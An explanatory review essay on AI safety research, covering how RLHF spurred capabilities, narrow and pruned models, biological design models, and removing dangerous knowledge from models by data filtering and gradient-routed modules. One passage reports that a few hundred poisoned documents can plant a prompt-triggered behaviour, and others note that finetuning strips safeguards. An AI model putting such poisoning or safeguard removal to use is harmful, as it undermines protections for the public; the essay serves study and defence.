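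This lets people teach a model behaviour that they can recognise but couldn't write down as a formula, such as politeness. It also makes the model far more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the method was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success then drew enormous sums of money into a race towards more powerful AI.

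*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) is Christiano's defense of the work, and its argument is largely about timing. Christiano argued that useful chatbots would have come anyway, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. Christiano also thought that holding the method back would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they realized what it could do. Nielsen finds the essay thoughtful but unconvincing. Nobody can measure how many months the method saved, but both agree that it made models more attractive as products.

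Hendrycks and Mazeika had already warned about this kind of side effect in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where they call it a *capabilities externality*. They argue that models that learn users' preferences about tasks tend to become more capable in general, because "users prefer smarter models". They propose that safety researchers measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it raises general abilities, such as image recognition accuracy. In their view, researchers should then try to improve the balance between the two, and more cautious researchers should avoid raising general abilities at all.

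Suppose ordinary models gain one point on a safety test for every point they gain in general ability. One method adds 12 points on the safety test and 10 in general ability, while another adds 9 points on the safety test and none in general ability. The first method has the better safety score, but only 2 of its 12 points go beyond what a more capable model would have gained anyway, compared with all 9 of the second method's points.

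Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of research that passes is *anomaly detection*, noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. It could help a company spot misuse. More accurate ordinary image-recognition models are also better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much. In a later review of research areas, Hendrycks expects the spillover to vary widely. The entry on truthfulness below also draws on the paper with Mazeika.

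| Aim of the research | Expected effect on general ability |
|---|---|
| Models that avoid gaining power | Lowers it somewhat |
| Resistance to deliberately altered images | Almost none |
| Models that don't assert what they hold to be false | Little, if researchers avoid working on accuracy |
| Truthfulness, including accuracy | Raises it |
| Learning which answers users like | Raises it |

Some safety problems only appear in very capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers still don't have to help build these models, because plenty of people are already advancing general abilities and safety researchers can study the results. This seems right for most projects, though it relies on companies giving outsiders access.

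Their measurements could still miss the kind of spillover that human feedback had. Ouyang and colleagues found that it lowered scores on several standard tests, but mixing in some of the original training mostly repaired the loss. The method's main effect was to make existing abilities easy for ordinary people to use, which brought in customers and then money for larger models. Someone who looked only at the test scores might have concluded that the method had no important spillover. A safety team should therefore also ask whether its method will help sell the product.

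### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen doubts that anyone can choose a deep ability's good uses without its bad ones. The most useful models will best capture how the world works, and such an understanding is neither good nor bad. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Physicists could not have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the weapons. The link is even closer in biology, because a scientist who learns how to make a virus spread less has often learned how to make it spread more.

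Nielsen adds that safeguards on a model don't last, because finetuning can remove them and armies or companies that want an unrestricted model will build one. So work that makes models better behaved mostly makes dangerous knowledge arrive sooner. Nielsen compares trying to build a safe model of biology to trying to make matches that can't start a harmful fire.

This is a strong argument against expecting a broad scientific model to have only good uses, but a much weaker one against choosing particular products. An air filter or a proof that a software library won't crash can't serve as many purposes as a theory of how viruses enter cells. The four tests favour such products because the products come late in the chain from understanding to use. Nielsen also concedes that the idea of turning a dial either way is only a rule of thumb, and that it doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on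 a chain reaction that either sustains itself or doesn't.

Deep understanding also doesn't force people to build everything it makes possible. Nielsen himself argues that almost all possible technologies will never exist because the number of possible designs grows so fast. It therefore matters which ones people explore. For example, *mirror bacteria* would have molecules that are mirror images of natural ones, and the bacteria might escape immune defences. Several scientists who had been working towards them publicly gave up that work after studying the danger, without having to give up biology.

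The order of inventions can also be surprisingly open. Sandberg notes that some technologies remain unused long after people know how to make them, until someone invests in them. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries earlier. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the pandemics that European ships brought to the Americas. So even if quantum mechanics was bound to make both transistors and bombs possible, people still had some influence over which to develop first.

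Nielsen's own answer is to make the world safer instead of making matches safer. By one estimate, the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014, on things like building materials, alarms and fire brigades, and still lost $55 billion to fires. This example is encouraging because people live quite safely with a dangerous technology that anyone can use. But the protection is expensive, and societies took thousands of years to develop it. A new weapon might not allow that much time, and good defences in most areas don't help much if the attack comes in an area where they are weak.

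Nielsen therefore supports efforts like defensive acceleration, and recommends judging a project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. The software proofs are a mixed case by that standard. Anyone can check and use them without Anthropic's permission, but writing them required Anthropic's model, and maintainers who want to keep their code verified may have to become Anthropic's customers. Nielsen admits to finding no good way around this, because even work on defence increasingly needs the companies' models.

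## Building a model that does one job

People can use a verified library or an air filter without a powerful model. Other products, like a program that reads scans, have to be models themselves. In those cases a developer can try to build a model that does its job and little else, hoping it will be less useful to criminals than a general one.

### The case for narrow models

Michaud and colleagues give several reasons to want narrow models. A coding assistant built on a general-purpose model has a lot of knowledge programmers never need, and some of it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A smaller model without that knowledge would also be cheaper to run.

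A narrow model should also be easier to check. Someone testing a program that reads handwritten digits knows that every input is a picture and every answer is one of ten digits. A chatbot accepts any request in any language, so its testers can't list everything it might be able to do.

Another argument for narrow models is that they are less able to act on their own, because doing so takes many skills. An agent that runs a whole fraud has to find victims, write to them, move money and react when a bank freezes an account. A criminal using a model with only one of those skills has to do the rest of the work.

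Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, applied similar reasoning to very advanced AI in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get the full range of AI's abilities from many separate services, each with a bounded task, without building a single general agent. Advocates of "tool AI" likewise want systems that answer a question or carry out a set task and leave the goals to people. A route planner, for example, finds the way to a destination the user has chosen.

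The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, separates three properties that a developer could limit: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It takes this division from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in favour of tool AI. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent about proteins but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. The Consensus describes systems that score high on all three as the hardest to control.

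Developers can limit autonomy by *sandboxing* an agent, or restricting what it can access. They can limit generality by suppressing a model's knowledge of risky subjects. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model when it is good enough, as it often is for summaries and simple factual questions. The Consensus admits that these methods are not always reliable or competitive with unrestricted systems.

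Much of this case is about loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes. It is weaker for misuse, because a person supplies the goal and can often supply the missing skills as well. The Consensus expects a future self-driving car to pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it can only drive, but a person could still use it to deliver a bomb.

A narrow model helps only if people use it in place of a general one. A fraudster who can't write phishing emails with a model that only reads scans will use a chatbot instead. The best opportunity for substitution is probably in open-weight releases. A company that wants outsiders to run and study its work could publish a narrow model and keep the general one on its own servers, where it can monitor users.

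### Three ways to build one

The most direct method is to train a new network only on data about the subject it needs to learn, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. The network can't learn much about subjects that are missing from its data. But some skills may be very hard to learn without others, as in the parity experiment.

In *distillation*, a small "student" network learns to copy a large "teacher". The student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer, which contains more information than the final answer alone. The teacher turns its raw score *z* for each answer into a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where a higher *temperature* *T* spreads the probabilities more evenly. Suppose a teacher scores a picture 10 for "8" and 4 for "6", and ignore the other digits. At a temperature of 1, it gives "8" a probability of 99.8%, so the student learns little except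 that the picture is an 8. At a temperature of 20, the probabilities are 57% and 43%, and the student also learns that this 8 looks somewhat like a 6. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

*Pruning* starts from the large network and deletes the parts that seem to matter least to a task the developer chooses. The most reliable way to estimate how much a part matters is to remove it alone and measure how much the network's error on the task changes. Doing this for every part is slow in a language model with many parts, so Michaud and colleagues also used a shortcut. They multiplied each weight in a part by the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, then added up the results and ignored the sign of the total. If a part has weights of 2 and −1, with slopes of 0.03 and 0.01, removing it should change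 the error by about 0.05. The shortcut assumes that each slope stays the same as its weight goes to zero, which may be far from true.

Pruning usually damages the wanted skill as well, so the developer then retrains what is left on the wanted task. Training the network with a penalty called *group lasso* before pruning can help. For each part, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a part with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5. Training lowers the sum of the error and the penalties, which shrinks parts that do little for the wanted task towards zero. The developer can then delete those parts with less damage.

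### Even digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues first compared these methods on handwritten digits. Their large network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy and had 2,400 units in its hidden layers. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. They measured how small each method could make the network and how many training examples the method needed.

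Pruning, with or without the group lasso penalty, beat both distillation and training from scratch. It generally needed fewer examples for a network of a given size. Only aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden units, about 1% of the original number. The best approach was often to cut the network down quickly, let its accuracy collapse, and then retrain it.

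The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about a billion weights. The narrow task was predicting the next fragment of text in files of Python code. Michaud and colleagues deleted between 50% and 95% of the model's neurons, along with at least half of the channels that carry information from one layer to the next, and retrained the rest on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of various sizes on similar files, either from scratch or by distillation from a Llama model with eight billion weights.

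The pruned models again did best, needing much less Python text than the others to reach a given accuracy at a given size. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each network size, so all the models could probably have done better.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of the general model. Meta had already paid to pretrain Llama on a huge amount of text, and the pruned models started from what it had learned. The result is useful for a company that has a general model and wants a small one for programmers, but it doesn't show that anyone could get an equally good Python model without first building a general one. Even if every narrow model were made by pruning, all the general models would still exist.

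### Where skills sit in a network

One of the findings is awkward for anyone hoping to cut out a harmful skill. Michaud and colleagues made two smaller versions of Llama by deleting half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels. In one version they deleted the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, and in the other they chose at random. The random version was worse at first, but retraining closed the gap. By the time the carefully pruned version had recovered the original model's error of about 1.3, the random version was at 1.301. (An error of 1.3 on this scale means that the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 27% on average.)

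If Llama's Python skill were in a separate set of neurons, random deletion would have destroyed about half of them, while careful deletion would have spared them. The two methods gave similar results, which suggests that the skill is spread across the network and shares its neurons with other skills. Retraining alone can't explain the recovery, because the pruned models learned from much less text than new networks did, so the surviving parts must have kept something useful.

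Part of the result may simply be due to an unreliable method of choosing which parts to delete. When Michaud and colleagues compared their shortcut for estimating the effect of a deletion with actual deletions, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons (on a logarithmic scale) but only 0.05 for channels. Choosing channels by that score was therefore close to choosing them at random. Michaud and colleagues say they can't rule out that a better way of finding the relevant parts would have improved the result.

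Whichever explanation is right, a developer can't assume that a pruned model has lost its other skills. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit networks on odd digits, or the Python models on anything except Python. A pruned coding model might have lost all its knowledge of poisons, or a little finetuning might be enough to recover it.

They did test for leftover skills in small networks trained on parity puzzles. Each network had learned two unrelated families of puzzles, and they wanted it to keep one and lose the other. They pruned each network as much as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted puzzles. A little extra training then brought back some of the unwanted skill in many networks, while in others it was permanently lost. The networks differed only in their size and random starting weights, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which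 outcome to expect.

Training with the group lasso penalty before pruning worked much better. In the network that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. But in Llama, the penalty slightly worsened Python predictions, and plain pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient, so they used that for the main comparison. So the method that did best on Python was not the one that removed unwanted skills most reliably in the small networks.

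Distillation may be better than pruning for reducing misuse, even though it needs more data. The student starts with random weights and sees only examples from the wanted subject, so it has fewer chances to pick up anything else. A fair test would be to take a pruned and a distilled model that are equally good at Python, finetune both on some other subject, and see which one learns it faster.

Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on what general models have learned. If a general model is a large collection of separate circuits for separate tasks, a developer should in principle be able to move the circuits for one task into a smaller model. If the general model's abilities come from a single general algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction between contingent and deep explanations of the general capability factor.

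### Narrow models that could do great harm

A model that knows only one subject can still be dangerous if that subject is dangerous. Python files include tools for breaking into networks as well as for keeping accounts. Biology is the more serious example, as Urbina and colleagues had already shown when they used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules.

Biological design models learn from the sequences and structures of living things instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict or invent molecules. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a set of models that includes a protein language model and one that predicts protein structures. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that the models came with a map of 6.8 billion proteins and that Biohub thinks the system can cut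 years of protein research to hours or days.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion weights and learned from nine trillion letters of genetic code from all domains of life. According to *The DNA Whisperers* (2026), it can predict which mutations cause disease and draft genomes as long as those of simple bacteria. It is narrower than a chatbot, since it can't write phishing emails, but it is very broad within biology. Its ability to draft genomes also makes it more worrying than most chatbots were a few years ago.

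The developers of some of these models evidently agreed that being narrow was not enough. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3, which it had trained without viral sequences or sequences from the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins.

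These exclusions cover narrower categories than "biology" or "proteins", and they have drawbacks. A model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. The exclusions can also be undone once the weights are public, because public databases contain the genomes of many such viruses and a skilled user can finetune the model on them. Finetuning still takes more expertise than typing a request, so leaving out the data probably helps most against people who could use a model but couldn't retrain one.

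### Competition from general models

Narrow models can replace general ones only if they do the same job at least as well, or much more cheaply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. Until recently, protein design had looked like a safe example of a job where narrow models met this condition.

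A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. A scientist designing one to stick to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a human cell, typically picks a shape that should fit, finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape, and decides which candidates to make in a laboratory. In OpenAI's first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and helped choose the candidates.

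The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that designs protein shapes. The two figures don't show that RFdiffusion is nearly twice as good, because they come from separate studies and some targets are much easier than others.

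In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the sequences of the parts of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. The models also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of the 272 redesigned fragments still bound. These rates are much higher, but the models started from molecules that already worked.

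On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs passed, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion, as 凤凰网 also reports. Nobody has yet made the MotifBench designs in a laboratory. OpenAI's earlier *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, which describes a specialised protein model called GPT-4b micro, warns that computer tests of such models are "often of limited value".

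Specialised models therefore still did part of the work in GPT-6.2's first experiment, and they did even more in a similar project at Anthropic. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that Claude chose, installed and ran existing design models instead of inventing the proteins unaided. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound to their targets, including designs for 14 of the 15 targets they could measure.

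Researchers are applying other general models to the same field. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes leading models working out what a protein does from its sequence alone, though it doesn't compare them with specialised methods. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, connected a general language model to a specialised structure predictor that it can call on when a question needs a structure. The protein training lowered the model's score on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. A company that sells only a protein model wouldn't care about that loss, which gives specialists some protection from general competitors.

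But these combinations weaken the safety case for narrow models. A protein-design program on its own has no goals, can't read a scientific paper and is hard for an amateur to operate. A general agent can supply the goals, read the papers and run the program for the amateur. Drexler's separate services would face the same problem if anyone could use one agent to coordinate them.

Keeping a narrow model private may not help much either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the biosecurity organisation's 2026 tests of an OpenAI model with the biological risk filters switched off. The model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work. If general models can rebuild a specialised tool from its published description, publishing the method but withholding the weights will delay a capable user less than it used to.

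Narrow models remain a good choice where the job is well defined and the subject is harmless, as with reading breast scans. In some fields, they may be the only sensible kind to publish. In protein design, scientists seem more likely to want one assistant that reads the literature, plans the experiment and runs the specialised programs. If so, a developer who wants to keep dangerous biology away from the public will have to do so within a general-purpose model.

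## Leaving a harmful ability out of a general model

*Data filtering* means removing selected material from the training data so that a model never learns it. This was fairly easy for the Arc Institute with Evo 2, because genome databases record which species each sequence comes from. Filtering is harder for a general-purpose model, which learns from hundreds of millions of documents on every subject, most without useful labels. A passage about making a virus more transmissible may be in the middle of a long article on public health, and the developer has to find and remove it without discarding much of the biology around it.

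### Filtering, step by step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on the same data without text related to dangerous biology.

The first step is to choose what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, genetic engineering and bioterrorism. The answers are harmless in themselves but close to harmful knowledge.

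Next, the developer classifies the documents. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for key terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then estimate how likely each flagged document was to concern the unwanted subject. Searching for words takes very little computation, so the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

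The developer then decides how much to remove. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strict filter discarded every document with two or more of the key terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A milder filter used the small language model to recheck flagged documents in the final phase and keep some of them, so it discarded only 5.0% of that phase's documents.

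The fourth step is to train the model on the remaining text. Each model learned from 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The models trained on filtered text saw some of it twice to reach that total.

Finally, the developer tests whether the model lacks the removed knowledge and still has related knowledge. A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing should get 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. To test related knowledge, they used school and college biology questions, and they also tested unrelated subjects such as law and history.

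### What the filtered models lost

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the version with separate answers. On the multiple-choice version, they kept somewhat more of the unwanted knowledge than models trained with *circuit breaking*, which is further training that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear loss in other subjects.

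The main advantage of filtering was its durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed subject, more than ten times what the other safeguards withstood. *Unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove an ability from a model, is less durable because it tends to suppress the knowledge while leaving much of it in the weights, so later training can bring it back.

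O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think a lack of good training text may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering an open-weight model works best against people who have computers but no experts. It would do less to stop a government weapons programme, which has both but also needs the model less.

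Replacing the removed biology papers with false versions didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with errors in them, then added the results to the training data. Models trained on these versions often scored higher on the dangerous questions than models trained with the papers simply removed. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them guess.

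### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic with a much smaller effect. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they first compared several ways to recognise it.

A good classifier needs high *precision* (P), the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and high *recall* (R), the share of harmful documents that it flags. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, but if only 1% of the documents are harmful, its F1 score is about 0.02. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counts as harmful, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model finetuned for the task scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues used the smaller model because running Claude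 on the whole collection would have cost too much.

Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude check the small model's choices, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They had measured the classifiers on documents that language models wrote for the test, and they suspect that real documents differ enough to make those scores misleading. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works, because the classifier's score alone isn't enough.

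With the small model as the filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin above guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

The drop is several times the stated margin of error of 0.4 points, so it is probably real. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. Chen and colleagues also did not determine how much of the lost knowledge finetuning could restore.

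### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a closely related subject.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to classify it, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine in one sentence and computer security in another. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank symbol replaces them.

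Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Models trained with either kind did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in unrelated subjects stayed about the same, but removing tokens slightly lowered biology scores.

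A developer may also want the filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

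### Why filtering suits some harms better

According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, filtering training data may work better against complex harms, like helping someone build a weapon, than against simple ones, like producing offensive text. Some researchers found that removing toxic text made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

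The explanation O'Brien and colleagues suggest is that helping with a weapon takes precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, while being offensive takes no special knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without medical text can recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words, whereas insults mostly use ordinary words.

This explanation fits the available results, though nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, filtering may help against biological weapons but will do almost nothing about phishing, because fraudulent emails read like ordinary ones.

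### Modules that a developer can switch off

Filtering the training data removes an ability for everyone, including a vaccine researcher who needs virology. A company could train a second model on the full data for such users. But if there are several dual-use subjects and customers need different ones, the company would need many expensive training runs.

*Gradient routing* can produce several versions of a model from one training run. The gradient is the set of slopes that determines which way the optimiser changes each weight. Normally, every document can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer uses each document's label to limit which weights it can change, so that knowledge of a subject collects in a known part of the network. Deleting that part after training should remove most of the knowledge.

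In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with a large shared *core* and a small *module* for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp poses little danger, but it stood in for a company's private code because it is rare and looks unlike the more popular languages.

The core contains everything the subjects share, including the parts that handle grammar and general knowledge. Each layer of the network also has one piece of every module, a tenth as wide as the core block beside it. Training proceeds in batches of text, and the subject of a batch determines what happens:

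| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | The module every time, the core half the time |
| Ordinary text | Core, plus a random module one time in five | Every part that ran |

The other three subjects work the same way as virology. A virology paper also contains plain English and general science, which is why it may sometimes change the core. Running a random module during some ordinary batches trains the core to work with or without modules.

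When the model is in use, a layer's output for an input *x* is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*x*) + *m*₃ · nuclear(*x*) + *m*₄ · Lisp(*x*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. A company could keep all the modules on its servers and turn on virology only for vetted users, or it could delete the modules before publishing the weights.

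Roland and colleagues also trained a tiny model on children's stories, with a module for stories about aliens. They gave it an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the module on, Samuel finds a small glowing alien. With it off, the story still makes sense, but Samuel looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields instead.

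### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how much of a subject a model has lost by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the point in the ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject as well as the tested model does. The *compute ratio* is the training computation up to that point divided by the computation in the ordinary model's whole training run. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good at the subject, and a ratio near 0 means the tested model has hardly learned it. Ideally, a model would score at least 1 on everything it should know and 0 on everything it shouldn't.

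To find the point, Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the ordinary model's prediction error during training. In a simplified form, the error after *s* steps is *L* = *As*^(−*α*), so the model reaches error *L* after (*A*/*L*)^(1/*α*) steps. Suppose *A* is 10 and *α* is 0.1 for virology, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final error is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 3.98. A model with its virology module off has an error of 4.20. The ordinary model reached that error after (10/4.20)^10, or about 5,850 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.59.

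An error only 6% higher therefore corresponds to about 41% less training. The reason for using the ratio is that even a small improvement takes a lot of computation late in training.

But much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which the core predicts well without having learned any virology, so a ratio of 0.59 doesn't mean that the model has learned 59% of virology. In examples that Roland and colleagues chose to illustrate this, switching off the nuclear module mostly worsened predictions of specialist words such as "fission" and hardly changed predictions of common words. A model could therefore have a ratio well above zero and still be useless to a physicist.

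For the same reason, these ratios aren't comparable with Rathi and Radford's results. Their 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a ratio of about 0.0001, but they removed unrelated tokens from their medical test text, whereas Roland and colleagues averaged over all the text in the papers.

Letting dual-use text change the core also makes removal less clean. In the children's stories, when such text never changed the core, the average ratio was 0.88 for subjects the model should keep and 0.69 for those it should lose. When it always did, the averages rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A developer who wants cleaner removal therefore has to accept a model that is slightly worse at the subjects it keeps.

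### One training run in place of five

The main test used models with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions: one without any of the four subjects, and four that each included one subject. Data filtering required a separate training run for each version. The model with modules provided all five in one run, using as much computation as training a single ordinary model.

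The modules closely matched filtering, both in what the model kept and in what it lost. With the virology module on, the model had a ratio of about 0.98 in that subject, so it was nearly as capable there as the ordinary model. With the modules off, a limited amount of further training on the removed subjects restored about as little ability as it did in the filtered models, but it restored most of what a model had lost through unlearning.

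A simpler method did almost as well with the same compute. Roland and colleagues trained a core without dual-use text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. Each add-on worked well alone, but the model got worse at all the subjects when all of them were active at once. The modules could be combined without this problem, though Roland and colleagues don't know why. A company whose customers each need only one restricted subject might reasonably prefer the add-ons.

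Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison for the version that keeps only virology, using models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the ratio on the three removed subjects fell, while general ability stayed close to that of the ordinary model. At every size, the modules' results stayed close to those of filtering.

Roland and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A small model mostly learns how language works, which it can learn from any text. A larger one also learns specialist facts, which it can't get from text on other subjects. The evidence is thinner for the two largest sizes, with only one run at each. The 5-billion-weight model also kept more virology than the trend predicts, probably because Roland and colleagues changed part of the training procedure without adjusting the rest.

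### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on identifying the dangerous text, and mistakes are unavoidable. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. If one million out of 100 million documents were dangerous, such a classifier would catch 980,000 of them, miss 20,000, and throw away about 1.25 million harmless documents.

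Nobody knows how much harm the missed documents would do in a very large model. The *International AI Safety Report* update warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model behave in an unwanted way when it receives a particular prompt, and in some studies this held regardless of the model's size. But learning to react to a prompt is much simpler than learning virology, so this doesn't prove that 20,000 missed papers would be enough to teach a model virology.

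Gradient routing seems to work much better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for models with 400 million weights. Filtering treats unlabelled text as harmless, so the filtered model learned from it and had a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lose. The gradient-routed model had a ratio of 0.60 once its modules were switched off, even though unlabelled text could change every part of it. It did slightly worse on ordinary text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

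The likely explanation is that once a module begins to specialise in a subject, it takes in more of what the model learns about that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with part of the network reserved for Spanish. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved part, even when no rule specified which weights to change. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

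They also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where articles about medicine and chemistry also contain a lot of biology. One filter removed only the biology articles. Another also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, so the model lost useful knowledge in those fields. Gradient routing removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the stricter filter. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general quality.

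This advantage may not justify changing how the network trains if the developer has a reliable classifier. It matters more for subjects where experts disagree about what is dangerous, or where no one has time to label enough examples.

### Abilities without a subject of their own

Virology is easier to filter out than hacking because it has its own vocabulary and journals, whereas hackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge. A filter that removed everything about memory errors would make a model worse at both preventing and exploiting them. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a harmful ability from useful ones that overlap heavily with it.

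Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't show that hacking ability can be separated from the rest of a model. The module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core kept learning from ordinary code. They measured only how well the model predicted such papers, so it is unclear whether switching off the module would make a capable model any worse at breaking into a computer. Opus 5 got better at writing exploits without deliberate cyber training, which suggests the core of a strong programming model would keep much of the skill.

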